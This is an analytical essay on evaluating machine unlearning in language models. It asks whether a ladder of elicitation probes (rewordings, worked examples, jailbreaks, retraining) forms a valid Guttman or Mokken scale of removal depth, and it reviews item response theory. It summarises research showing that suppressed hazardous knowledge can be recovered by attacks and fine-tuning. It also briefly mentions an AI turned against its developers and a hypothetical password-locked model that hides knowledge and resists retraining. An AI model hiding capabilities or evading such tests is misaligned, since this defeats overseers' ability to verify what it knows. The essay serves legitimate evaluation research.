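# Graded probes as a measure of how deeply a capability has been removed from a language model

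## What it means to remove a capability, and what graded probes are meant to show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses certain knowledge or abilities but keeps the rest. In large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, developers use it to honour requests to delete private or copyrighted text, and to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Checking whether it has worked is hard, because a model that fails to answer a question may have lost the answer or may still contain it without outputting it. Testers therefore start with plain questions and move on to rewordings, worked examples, adversarial prompts and further training. Ordered by strength, these probes and techniques form an elicitation ladder, and each level is a rung. The rung at which the knowledge comes back might be used to measure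 how deep the removal went, but whether that measurement is valid depends first on what "removal" means.

### Why take knowledge out of a model

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users get round this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Developers could also filter dangerous text out of the training data, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an adversary can put the information back by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small data set. Filtering also means repeating the whole of pretraining, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call impractical with data sets as large as today's. Unlearning is meant to improve on both methods by producing a model that has nothing to reveal even when a jailbreak succeeds.

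Fabien Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* extends the argument from human misuse to the model itself. An AI system working against its developers would find it harder to threaten anyone with a pathogen if its weights contained no knowledge of virology. Roger also notes that removal cannot block a criminal's attack while allowing a student's security exercise, since both draw on the same knowledge, and that it cannot stop a model from working a fact out again or getting it from the prompt. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats dual-use knowledge as a main reason why unlearning cannot be a complete safety solution. The prompt also matters for measurement, because when it contains the answer, the model's response shows nothing about what the weights contain.

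### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that determine its behaviour), from suppression, which targets its outputs. ICCU, a system Pan and Wang describe in *ICCU* (2026), is a pure case of suppression. It turns the material to be forgotten into written refusal rules and applies them when a question arrives, leaving the weights unchanged. With one model, it refused 96% of a set of hazardous biology questions and only about 3% of questions from a general-knowledge test. To a tester who asked only plain questions, the model would appear to have forgotten almost everything it was supposed to forget.

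Most methods do alter the weights, and then nobody can tell from the procedure alone which of the two has happened. Removal can be defined in two ways. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, divide the full training data into a forget set, the precisely specified part whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is (approximately) indistinguishable from a retain model, meaning one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. A retain model may get some forget-set questions partly right from general knowledge, so refusing every one of them moves a model further from this standard.

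Deeb and Roger instead define removal for single facts, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose the other answer had been true, and developers had trained and then unlearned a model in the same way. If the final weights would not differ predictably between that world and ours, the information is gone. In symbols, removal is complete when I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess.

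These definitions can conflict for hazardous knowledge. If a dangerous ability follows from harmless texts in the retain set, the retain model has it too, and under the first definition an unlearned model may keep it. That would not satisfy a developer worried about weapons. Yoon and colleagues conclude that hazard work should not be called "unlearning", though people still commonly use the word for both aims.

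### The main families of method

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the loss (the measure of how badly the model predicts a text) until the correct answers become unlikely. Preference training, chiefly negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forget-set answers as rejected responses and pushes the model away from them. It is less likely to wreck the model than plain gradient ascent. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The last family of methods disturbs the model's internal representations. In RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced, training pushes the model's hidden states (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) towards a fixed random direction on hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text.

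The surveys disagree about which of these methods remove anything. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention, with gradient ascent and NPO under removal, and "I don't know" training and RMU under suppression. Yoon and colleagues put gradient ascent and NPO under suppression of output likelihood. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues classify only what methods aim to do, and they review findings that many methods aimed at removal behave like suppression in practice.

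Deeb and Roger's results support the same conclusion. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, applied unlearning to a model to remove them, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning with every method they tried, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

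### TOFU and WMDP

Two test beds recur throughout this literature. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, a model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning set. Producing the retain model therefore takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model again without the chosen authors.

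TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with that retain model. For each forget-set question, the tester computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model assigns to several wrong answers divided by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one, with each probability adjusted for length. Each model yields a distribution of these ratios. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, then gives a p-value. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models. Maini and colleagues tried four baseline methods. On the smallest forget set, none reached a p-value of 0.05, so the test detected a difference even though the set's 40 questions gave it little power. On the larger sets, the models that scored well had become unusable for other purposes.

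WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests real knowledge. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by specialists. Random guessing would score 25%. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they chose knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning with RMU lowered the model Yi-34B's score from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on cybersecurity, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The researchers did not try to unlearn the chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit justified the loss of general ability. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, they also tested a smaller model on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. It scored about the same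 on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

That is decent evidence that the proxy tracks the real target, at least for biology, with one model and one method. It does not address the separate faults of multiple-choice scores. WMDP also has no retain model. The knowledge it tests entered during pretraining, from sources that nobody has fully listed, so Yoon and colleagues describe it as a measure of capability suppression.

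TOFU includes a reference model that never learned the facts to be removed, but those facts were added by a short round of fine-tuning. WMDP covers the kind of knowledge developers worry about but has no such reference model. Results may not carry over from one to the other. Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning holds up for facts from pretraining.

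### The inference a ladder invites

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal as an unlearned model that remains unable to show the unwanted behaviour under knowledge-extraction attacks, in foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. Tests like these can easily be ranked, and Doshi and Stickland (2024) come close to doing so in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They tested two methods, RMU and LLMU, and found that simply rewording the question, or placing five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data almost fully restored performance.

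Put in order, three of these techniques would support the following reading of a model's results.

| Plain question | Reworded question | Training on unrelated data | What the pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers | answers | answers | nothing removed |
| fails | answers | answers | shallow suppression |
| fails | fails | answers | deeper suppression |
| fails | fails | fails | removed, or out of reach |

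Three rungs with two outcomes each allow eight patterns, and only these four fit the ladder. A model that answered the reworded question but failed after the training, for example, would fit none of them. When the four patterns cover the data, a single number, the lowest rung that works, captures all the information the ladder gives about a model. Psychologists call this structure a Guttman scale, an ordered set of items on which passing a harder one implies passing every easier one.

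The direction of the scale is easy to get backwards. A model passes an item on the ladder by producing the target knowledge, and, as in a school test, the hardest item is the one that the fewest models pass. Retraining is therefore the easiest item, since the strongest technique draws the knowledge out of the most models, and the bare question is the hardest because it gives the model no help. The items measure how accessible the knowledge is, so passing more of them means the removal was shallower.

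### What the inference assumes

First, all the rungs have to measure the same trait. A model can fail to answer a plain question because the fact is gone, because it has learned to decline, or because RMU has scrambled its processing of the topic. These are not obviously different amounts of one thing. A clever prompt might be enough to overcome a trained refusal, while scrambled hidden states might require retraining. The rung at which the model recovers the answer would then indicate which method the developers used, but reveal little about how much knowledge remains.

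The rungs must also keep the same order for every model, and early results on RMU cast doubt on whether they do. Li and colleagues ran an automated adversarial attack that drew answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states did barely better than chance. Li and colleagues took these failures as signs that the knowledge was out of reach, though they allowed that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". However, Deeb and Roger cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on RMU models that had withstood many automated attacks, so the technical sophistication of an attack was a poor guide to its strength.

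Newer comparisons find similar problems among the lower-graded probes. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods and most of the models tested, questions needing several steps of reasoning recovered more of the target knowledge than direct questions did. Ordinary prompt difficulty, meaning how hard a probe is for reasons other than the target knowledge, should produce the opposite order. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that methods such as gradient ascent and NPO suppress knowledge only under the phrasings they were trained against, whereas methods that edit the weights directly make the model forget it across phrasings but also damage some retained knowledge. Paraphrasing is therefore a much more powerful technique against the first group than against the second.

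A rung must not teach the model the answer, either. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), some of the worked examples placed before a question come from the forget test set, and some of the background passages come from the forget set's training text. A correct answer after such help might come from the model's memory or from the prompt. This concern is greater with retraining, which is why Deeb and Roger kept the facts they trained on separate from the facts they tested. They required that the training not help a model that had never learned either group, a condition that is useful more generally. A commenter on Roger's essay suggested that cleanly removing a subject might leave a gap that matches it exactly, which a little related training would fill. The reply was that a gap so easily filled offers little protection against misuse. That seems right about safety, but it doesn't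 settle whether the knowledge was still there before the retraining.

Finally, a model must not fail any rung for reasons unrelated to the target. A model with poor Swahili will fail a question in Swahili even if it knows the answer, and one damaged by unlearning may be unable to follow a long prompt. Mistaking such failures for removal is more dangerous at the top of the ladder. Another comment under the essay describes a hypothetical model that hides its knowledge unless the prompt contains a password and that also resists fine-tuning. It would fail every rung even though the information was still in its weights.

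### Three senses of depth

"Deep" unlearning may mean any of three things. One, the sense used so far, is how strong the elicitation must be to reveal the knowledge.

Another measure of depth is the amount of retraining needed to restore the capability. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible if brief relearning returns a model to roughly its original performance, and irreversible if it does not. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive deletion requests on a model. With gentle updates, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning brought it to 80.0%. With aggressive updates, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. That would count as very deep removal, except that accuracy on the retain set had also collapsed and stayed at 1.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore reserve "irreversible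 forgetting" for cases in which the lasting damage is confined to the forget set. Deeb and Roger point out that, without a reliable baseline, nobody can say how many training steps would distinguish knowledge that was hidden from knowledge that was absent.

The third sense of depth concerns the stack of layers through which a language model processes text. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) define depth as how far unlearning penetrates the model's internals instead of merely altering its final outputs, and they measure it with their Unlearning Depth Score. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found a parallel in image classifiers, where most of 12 unlearning methods left the supposedly forgotten information in the intermediate layers.

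The senses may well agree in some cases. Xu and colleagues argue that small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's scores while leaving its internal features intact, and such a change would be shallow in the layers and quick to reverse. But the definitions don't require the senses to agree. Deeb and Roger note that some methods aim directly at making fine-tuning slow or difficult, and a model treated this way could need a great deal of retraining to regain the capability while still holding every fact it held before.

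## Cumulative scales: what Guttman and Mokken require of ordered items

The theory of ordered items comes largely from opinion research. During the Second World War, a branch of the US War Department surveyed soldiers about their morale, fears and plans for peacetime. Louis Guttman, a social scientist who worked on the surveys, wanted to know when the answers to several questions could be ranked on a single line. He set out the conditions in a series of papers in the 1940s, and *Measurement and Prediction* (Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues, 1950) gives the fullest account of them. A ladder of probes must meet these conditions if the lowest rung that works is to summarize how a model did on all the others.

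### The perfect scale

One of Guttman's examples is a statistics test about a population of voters, 60% of them Democrats. Question 1 asks for the probability that one voter picked at random is a Democrat, question 2 for the probability that two voters both are, and question 3 for the probability that at least three out of ten are. Suppose 80% of the people tested get question 1 right, 40% question 2 and 10% question 3. With right answers marked 1 and wrong ones 0, a perfect scale allows only four patterns, as on the three-rung ladder.

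| Score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The 1s form a triangle. (Guttman's 1944 chart, which *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) reprints, shows a parallelogram because it has separate columns for right and wrong answers.) A score of 2 here always means that the person answered questions 1 and 2 correctly. Guttman defines a scale as a set of items for which a person's rank alone reproduces all of that person's answers. When the items have only two outcomes, this is equivalent to requiring that a higher-ranked person do at least as well on every item as a lower-ranked one. "Knows more" then has an exact meaning, because someone who scores 3 knows everything that someone who scores 2 knows, and something else.

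Items can form a perfect scale without correlating strongly. In the statistics test, questions 2 and 3 correlate at only 0.41 because four times as many people pass question 2 as question 3. They still form a scale because nobody passes question 3 and fails question 2, which leaves that cell of the cross-table empty. Methods based on correlations can miss this pattern. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Van Schuur, 2003) uses invented answers from 100 people about six political activities, arranged to form a perfect scale. Principal component analysis, which groups items by how strongly they correlate, split the activities into three rare ones and three common ones, as if they measured two different things.

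### Counting errors

Real answers hardly ever fit perfectly, so Guttman measured how far they fall short with the coefficient of reproducibility:

reproducibility = 1 − (number of errors ÷ number of responses)

An error is an answer that the person's rank predicts wrongly. Guttman accepted a set of items as a scale if rank correctly predicted at least 90% of the answers, a threshold the book describes as "arbitrarily set". With five questions and 100 people, that allows up to 50 errors in 500 answers.

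*Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching handout from California State University, Northridge, gives an example in which ten people agreed (1) or disagreed (0) with each of five statements.

| Respondent | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
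| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An error is a response on the wrong side of a line drawn across each column, with agreement expected above the line and disagreement below. Even the best-placed lines leave two errors under statement 2 and one each under statements 3, 4 and 5. Five errors in 50 responses give a reproducibility of exactly 0.90.

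But the result depends on how errors are counted. If each answer is compared with the one predicted by the respondent's total score, respondents 5, 6 and 7, who each have a total of 3, should have agreed only with statements 1 to 3. Each of them missed one of those statements and agreed with a later one, which counts as two errors each. The six errors give a reproducibility of 0.88, so the same data now fail the test. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, in Rasch Measurement Transactions, traces this ambiguity to a difference in practice between Guttman, who arranged rows and columns to minimise errors, and two widely used statistics programs, which treated everyone with the same total alike.

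The army surveys show that the coefficient, when used with care, could separate items that form a scale from items that don't. Nine physical symptoms of fear under fire, from a pounding heart (84% of combat veterans) to urinating in one's pants (9%), gave a reproducibility of 0.92, so it made sense to rank soldiers by how afraid they were. A list of worries before a parachute jump gave only 0.77, and Stouffer and colleagues concluded that the paratroopers differed in what they feared and could not be ranked by how much they feared. Likewise, if unlearned models fail for different reasons, it may not be possible to rank them by how deeply the capability has been removed.

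### Why a high coefficient proves little

Suppose 90% of respondents pass an easy item, 10% pass a hard one, and the two results are independent. A respondent breaks the order only by failing the easy item and passing the hard one, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. Even if both of that respondent's answers count as errors, reproducibility is 0.99. The two unrelated items look like an almost perfect scale because few respondents fail the easy item and few pass the hard one.

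The same calculation for unrelated items at other spacings shows where the trouble starts.

| Pass rates of two unrelated items | Respondents who break the order | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 70% and 30% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 90% and 10% | 1% | 0.99 |

A pair at 70% and 30% already meets Guttman's threshold, a problem he knew about. An item that 80% of people pass cannot have a reproducibility below 0.80, regardless of the other items, so the book tells researchers to include items that about half of respondents pass. It also recommends using at least ten items if they have only two outcomes, with several passed by between 30% and 70% of people. The army's own examples did not always meet this standard. A seven-question quiz on current events had a reproducibility of 0.93, but at least 70% of soldiers correctly answered each of four questions, and the book acknowledges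 that the result "does not indicate high reliability".

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Six questions about readiness for combat had a coefficient of reproducibility of 0.94, yet ten of the 100 soldiers fell into two clusters whose answers broke the order in the same places. The errors came from two questions, which asked whether the soldier wanted to go into battle and whether he felt trained for it. These were different variables, which could not be seen from the coefficient alone.

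One common correction subtracts the agreement that the pass rates alone would produce. In the Northridge example, guessing the more common answer to every statement would be right 60% of the time on average. The improvement from 0.60 to 0.90 is three-quarters of the largest possible improvement, so the handout reports a "coefficient of scalability" of 0.75, against a conventional minimum of about 0.60. This correction doesn't solve the problem. For the unrelated pair with pass rates of 90% and 10%, guessing the more common answer is right 90% of the time and reproducibility is 0.99, so the corrected coefficient is 0.90, higher than for the handout's five statements.

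### Loevinger's H

The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a better comparison in the 1940s. Instead of asking how many errors there are among all the responses, her coefficient H compares the errors with the number that unrelated items with the same pass rates would produce:

H = 1 − (observed errors ÷ errors expected if the items were unrelated)

An error here means that a respondent passes the harder item of a pair and fails the easier one. Van Schuur gives an example with 100 people, of whom 60 pass one item and 20 pass the other. If the items were unrelated, we would expect 20 × 40 ÷ 100 = 8 people to pass the harder item and fail the easier one. Only two do, so H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For the unrelated pair at 90% and 10%, the observed and expected errors are both 1%, so H is 0. H is 0 at every spacing in the table above, which correctly shows that the items are unrelated, as reproducibility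 failed to do.

H also equals the covariance of the two items (how far they vary together) divided by the largest covariance their pass rates allow. A perfect scale therefore has an H of 1 even when its ordinary correlations are modest.

For more than two items, H is one minus the ratio of observed to expected errors, each summed over all pairs. In the Northridge data, respondent 5 has the pattern 10101, which contains three errors: statement 3 without 2, 5 without 2, and 5 without 4. Respondents 6 and 7 have two errors each, so the total is seven against 17.3 expected, and H is about 0.60. Ten people are far too few for a reliable estimate. Counting errors for each respondent separately helps find those who do not fit the scale. Van Schuur notes that the pattern 00111, from someone who fails the two easiest of five items and passes the three hardest, contains six errors.

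Several formulas go by the name "coefficient of scalability", so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula. Rasch Measurement Transactions compared H with an alternative that divides by the maximum possible number of errors, and the two gave very different values for the same simulated data.

### Mokken's two models

Guttman's scale is deterministic, so anyone above an item's level passes it and anyone below fails. In a 1971 book, Robert Mokken replaced this certainty with probability. Each item has a curve that gives the chance of passing it at each level of the underlying trait. In Guttman's scale the curve is a single step from 0 to 1. Mokken allowed it almost any shape, whereas the Rasch model gives every item the same S-shaped curve.

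Monotone homogeneity, the weaker of Mokken's two models, makes three assumptions. One trait underlies all the items. The chance of passing an item never falls as the trait rises. And among people at the same level of the trait, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. If all three hold, the number of items passed ranks people on the trait, apart from chance error.

To check the assumption that curves rise, researchers can group respondents by their score on all the other items. Van Schuur did this with nine questions on religious belief that 1,019 Dutch people had answered. The share who believed in reincarnation rose steadily with the number of other beliefs held, from 7% among people with none to 98% among people with seven, but fell to 93% among people with all eight. The drop was statistically significant, so a researcher might reasonably remove the question from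 the scale.

Double monotonicity also requires that the item response curves do not cross. For items with two outcomes, this guarantees an invariant item ordering, in which the items have the same order of difficulty at every level of the trait. Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2010), in *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*, stress the importance of this ordering for hierarchical scales, and an elicitation ladder is meant to be one.

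If a model's score is the lowest rung that works, the ladder must satisfy double monotonicity as well as monotone homogeneity. Suppose that rewording a question recovers more of a capability than worked examples do in lightly suppressed models, but less in heavily suppressed ones. Both techniques could still satisfy monotone homogeneity, and the *number* of successful techniques would still rank the models. But the two techniques would have no fixed order, so "the lowest rung that works" would not mean the same thing for every model.

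Real questionnaires often satisfy monotone homogeneity but not the stronger requirement of double monotonicity. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) examined a 14-item well-being scale. All 14 items fitted monotone homogeneity, but four violated double monotonicity. The paper also examined a 12-item questionnaire on mental distress, which fitted double monotonicity only when split into two six-item scales, one worded positively and the other negatively.

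Stochl and colleagues add that a failure of double monotonicity may indicate differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. The uneven effect of paraphrasing across unlearning methods, described earlier, would be an example if it remained at equal levels of residual knowledge.

Analysts following Mokken usually start with H. Every pair of items should have an H above 0, and each item's H with all the others should be above 0.3. Stochl and colleagues give the customary labels for a scale: weak if its H is between 0.3 and 0.4, medium if between 0.4 and 0.5, and strong if above 0.5. These thresholds are conventions, and they concern how well the items order *respondents*. A companion coefficient, Hᵀ, assesses the order of the items by applying the same calculation with the rows and columns of the data exchanged. If Hᵀ is below 0.3, the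 item order is too inaccurate to be of practical use.

### The dispute over H

In *The Mokken Scale* (1986), Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen argued that H does not measure what Mokken's models require. They reasoned that when a model holds, a coefficient of fit should not depend on features the model leaves unspecified. H depends on how far apart the items are, how steeply their curves rise, and how widely the respondents vary, and Mokken's models specify none of these.

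Spacing two items further apart in difficulty can raise H even when the respondents and the trait stay the same. Suppose half the respondents are strong, with odds of 3 to 1 of passing an item of medium difficulty, and half are weak, with odds of 1 to 3. For two medium items, H is 0.25. A more widely spaced pair might have an easier item that triples everyone's odds and a harder item that cuts them to a third. Strong respondents pass these 90% and 50% of the time, and weak ones 50% and 10%, so H rises to 0.44. Both pairs satisfy double monotonicity, but only the spaced pair clears Mokken's bound, and it counts as a medium scale.

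The spread of respondents' trait levels also matters. If everyone had the same level, H would be 0 however good the items were, because there would be no differences to detect. Roskam and colleagues also worried about using H to choose items. The procedure discards items that lie close to others, even when those items fit the model and would make the total score more reliable. Lowering the bound on H would bring them back, but it would also admit items that do not measure the trait at all. Roskam and colleagues concluded that H is still what Loevinger intended, a measure of how closely the answers in a particular sample resemble a perfect Guttman scale.

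Mokken, Lewis and Sijtsma defended the approach on the basis of its purpose. Mokken and Lewis (1982), in *A nonparametric approach to the analysis of dichotomous item responses*, had presented it as a theory built on purely ordinal assumptions and separated the construction of a test from its use to measure people. In reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Sijtsma described a two-phase analysis in which researchers first use H to select items and then check separately whether those items satisfy double monotonicity. On this view, it is not a fault that H favours items with steep curves, because such items separate respondents well. Stochl and colleagues likewise describe H as a measure of how accurately the items order respondents. Roskam and colleagues answered that the two phases rest on different theories and can conflict.

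The critics are right about the arithmetic, and Roskam and colleagues quote a 1983 chapter by Niemöller and van Schuur, themselves users of the method, which grants that H depends on how alike the respondents are. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) nevertheless reports rapid growth in the method's popularity over the preceding decade. The defence works for someone designing a questionnaire, who wants a short list of questions that sorts people cleanly and can check the order afterwards. But it gives little help to someone, such as a tester with an elicitation ladder, who already has a set of items and wants to take a high H as proof that they measure one trait in one fixed order.

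### Rungs that are far apart in strength

Testers tend to choose rungs that differ plainly in strength, such as a bare question, a reworded one and a round of retraining. Wide spacing makes the ladder more likely to keep its order, because two curves that lie far apart are less likely to cross within the range of models tested, but it also makes that order very hard to test.

Suppose that 18 of 20 unlearned models produce the knowledge after retraining, which is the easiest item, and that two produce it when simply asked the question, which is the hardest. Even if success on the two items were unrelated, there would be an 81% chance that no model passed the hardest item but failed the easiest, and H would then be 1. Using H instead of reproducibility removes the inflation on average, but a perfect value is weak evidence with so few models and so few expected errors.

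The middle rungs provide most of the evidence, because models have a fair chance of breaking the order there. Guttman advised using ten or more items, several of them near the middle, for this reason, and a ladder of three or four widely separated techniques falls well short of that. Treating each forgotten fact as a respondent, instead of each model, would give far more respondents, but it would also change the question, because an order that holds across the facts in one model may not hold across models.

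The H values of different ladders also cannot be compared directly. A ladder tends to have a higher H if its rungs are more widely spaced or if it is tested on a more varied set of models, even if the rungs measure the trait no better. For example, adding a few models that have never undergone unlearning and that pass every rung would usually raise H without changing the rungs.

Guttman also held that items can form a scale in one population and not in another. Questions about satisfaction with army life formed a scale among Air Force combat units but not among men in the Air Force's technical schools, whose circumstances gave the questions a different meaning. Stouffer and colleagues insist that nobody can then say one group is more satisfied than the other, because the groups differ in kind. By the same rule, if a ladder is cumulative for models treated with NPO but not for models treated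 with RMU, comparing the rungs at which they recover their knowledge would not show which removal was deeper.

Even a perfect order among the items would not show which trait produced it. Guttman required researchers to decide from the items' content what they were about, and warned that an item can fit a scale merely because it correlates with the subject, without being part of it. For example, a set of prompts might differ only in how hard they are to follow, from a short question in English to a long one in a language the model barely knows. More capable models would get further through the set, and the results could form a perfect triangle even if every model had exactly the same target knowledge.

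## Item response models and tests for a single trait

Item response theory (IRT) gives separate numbers for how hard a question is and how able the respondent is, whereas Guttman's and Mokken's scales put items in order without measuring difficulty and ability separately. IRT models calculate the chance of a correct answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties, and examination boards use them to compare pupils who sat different papers. Testers who use an elicitation ladder have a similar problem, since a language model may fail a rung either because it has lost the knowledge or because the rung is hard.

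### The Rasch model and its two-parameter extension

Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, began with children reading aloud. He assumed that the number of words a child misreads depends on the product of two numbers, one for the child and one for the text. For intelligence tests, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed that the odds of a correct answer are a product of the same kind. Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference, which gives the form in use today:

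P(X = 1) = exp(θ − β) ÷ [1 + exp(θ − β)]

X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, θ is the respondent's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.72.

In *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, Tutz (2019) derives the same formula another way. On each attempt, a respondent's performance is their ability plus random noise, and they pass if it exceeds a threshold, β. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, the result is the Rasch model. Ability and the difficulty β are therefore on the same scale, and a respondent is more likely to pass than fail when their ability exceeds β.

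The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, α, to each item:

P(X = 1) = exp[α(θ − β)] ÷ {1 + exp[α(θ − β)]}

The larger α is, the more sharply the chance of success rises around β. Van Schuur notes that as α grows without limit, the curve becomes the single step of a Guttman scale. At finite values of α, the curves of items with different discriminations cross. Suppose item A has α = 2 and β = 0.5, while item B has α = 0.5 and β = 0. At ability 0, a respondent has a 27% chance on A and a 50% chance on B. At ability 2, the chances are 95% and 73%, so A is harder than B for weak respondents but easier for strong ones.

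Summarizing a test by the number of correct answers implicitly assumes the Rasch model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof that if answers are independent at a given ability, and the total score holds all the information they give about that ability, then the answers must follow Rasch's formula. Under the two-parameter model, an answer to a highly discriminating item should count for more.

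### What the models assume

Both models make the same three assumptions as the weaker of Mokken's models, and also fix the exact shape of the curves. In symbols, a single trait (unidimensionality) means that θ is one number, and curves that never fall (monotonicity) mean that P(θ₁) ≤ P(θ₂) whenever θ₁ < θ₂. Independence at a given θ (local independence) means that the chances of the separate answers multiply:

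P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₖ = xₖ | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₖ = xₖ | θ)

Items can satisfy local independence and still correlate strongly. Suppose half of a group has a 90% chance of passing each of two items and the other half has a 10% chance. Within each half the answers are independent, yet 41% of the whole group would pass both items, compared with 25% if the items were unrelated. Rasch noted that differences in ability produce such correlations. Tests for a single trait check for correlation that remains after accounting for ability.

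The assumptions have to be tested together. According to *A comparative study of test dimensionality assessment procedures under nonparametric IRT models* (van Abswoude, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2004), no data could contradict unidimensionality and local independence unless the curves are also restricted. Without such a restriction, an analyst could give every possible pattern of answers its own point on a line. A respondent's position would then determine all of their answers, and local independence would hold trivially, but the curves would jump up and down, which monotonicity rules out.

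### What a score cannot separate

In the Rasch model, only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the chance of success.

| Ability θ | Difficulty β | θ − β | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

If a score falls from 73% to 50%, the respondent may have become less able or the questions may have become harder. Repeating the test more times would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not show which had happened. Adding the same number to every ability θ and every difficulty β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Rasch set the zero by choosing a reference item and setting its parameter to zero. The two-parameter model also has no natural unit, since doubling every θ and β and halving every discrimination α leaves the probabilities unchanged.

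Some comparisons are possible without knowing anyone's ability. For example, we can compare two items with difficulties 0 and 1 by counting only the people who pass exactly one of them.

| Ability | Pass only the easier item | Pass only the harder item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 8.7% | 2.72 |

The ratio depends only on the gap between the two difficulties, so testers can estimate that gap from strong respondents, weak ones or a mixture. Rasch required that comparisons between items not depend on who answered them, and that comparisons between people not depend on which items they answered. He also used this property to check his models. When he grouped the children by their total number of misreadings, he found that the relative difficulty of the texts was the same for good and poor readers. The two-parameter model lacks this property when items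 differ in discrimination, because the ratio then changes with ability.

These ratios compare one item with another, or one respondent with another. They do not show whether a whole set of questions has become harder for a respondent between two sittings, which we need to know to compare a language model before and after unlearning.

### Anchor items

Examination boards deal with this problem by including some of the same questions in both tests. The board already knows the difficulty of these anchor items from earlier testing. Suppose a pupil passes 73% of anchor items of difficulty 0 in the autumn, and scores 50% on a new paper in the spring. If the pupil still passes 73% of the anchors, ability has stayed at 1 and the new questions have a difficulty of 1. If the pupil now passes only 50% of the anchors, ability has fallen to 0 and the new questions have a difficulty of 0, like the anchors.

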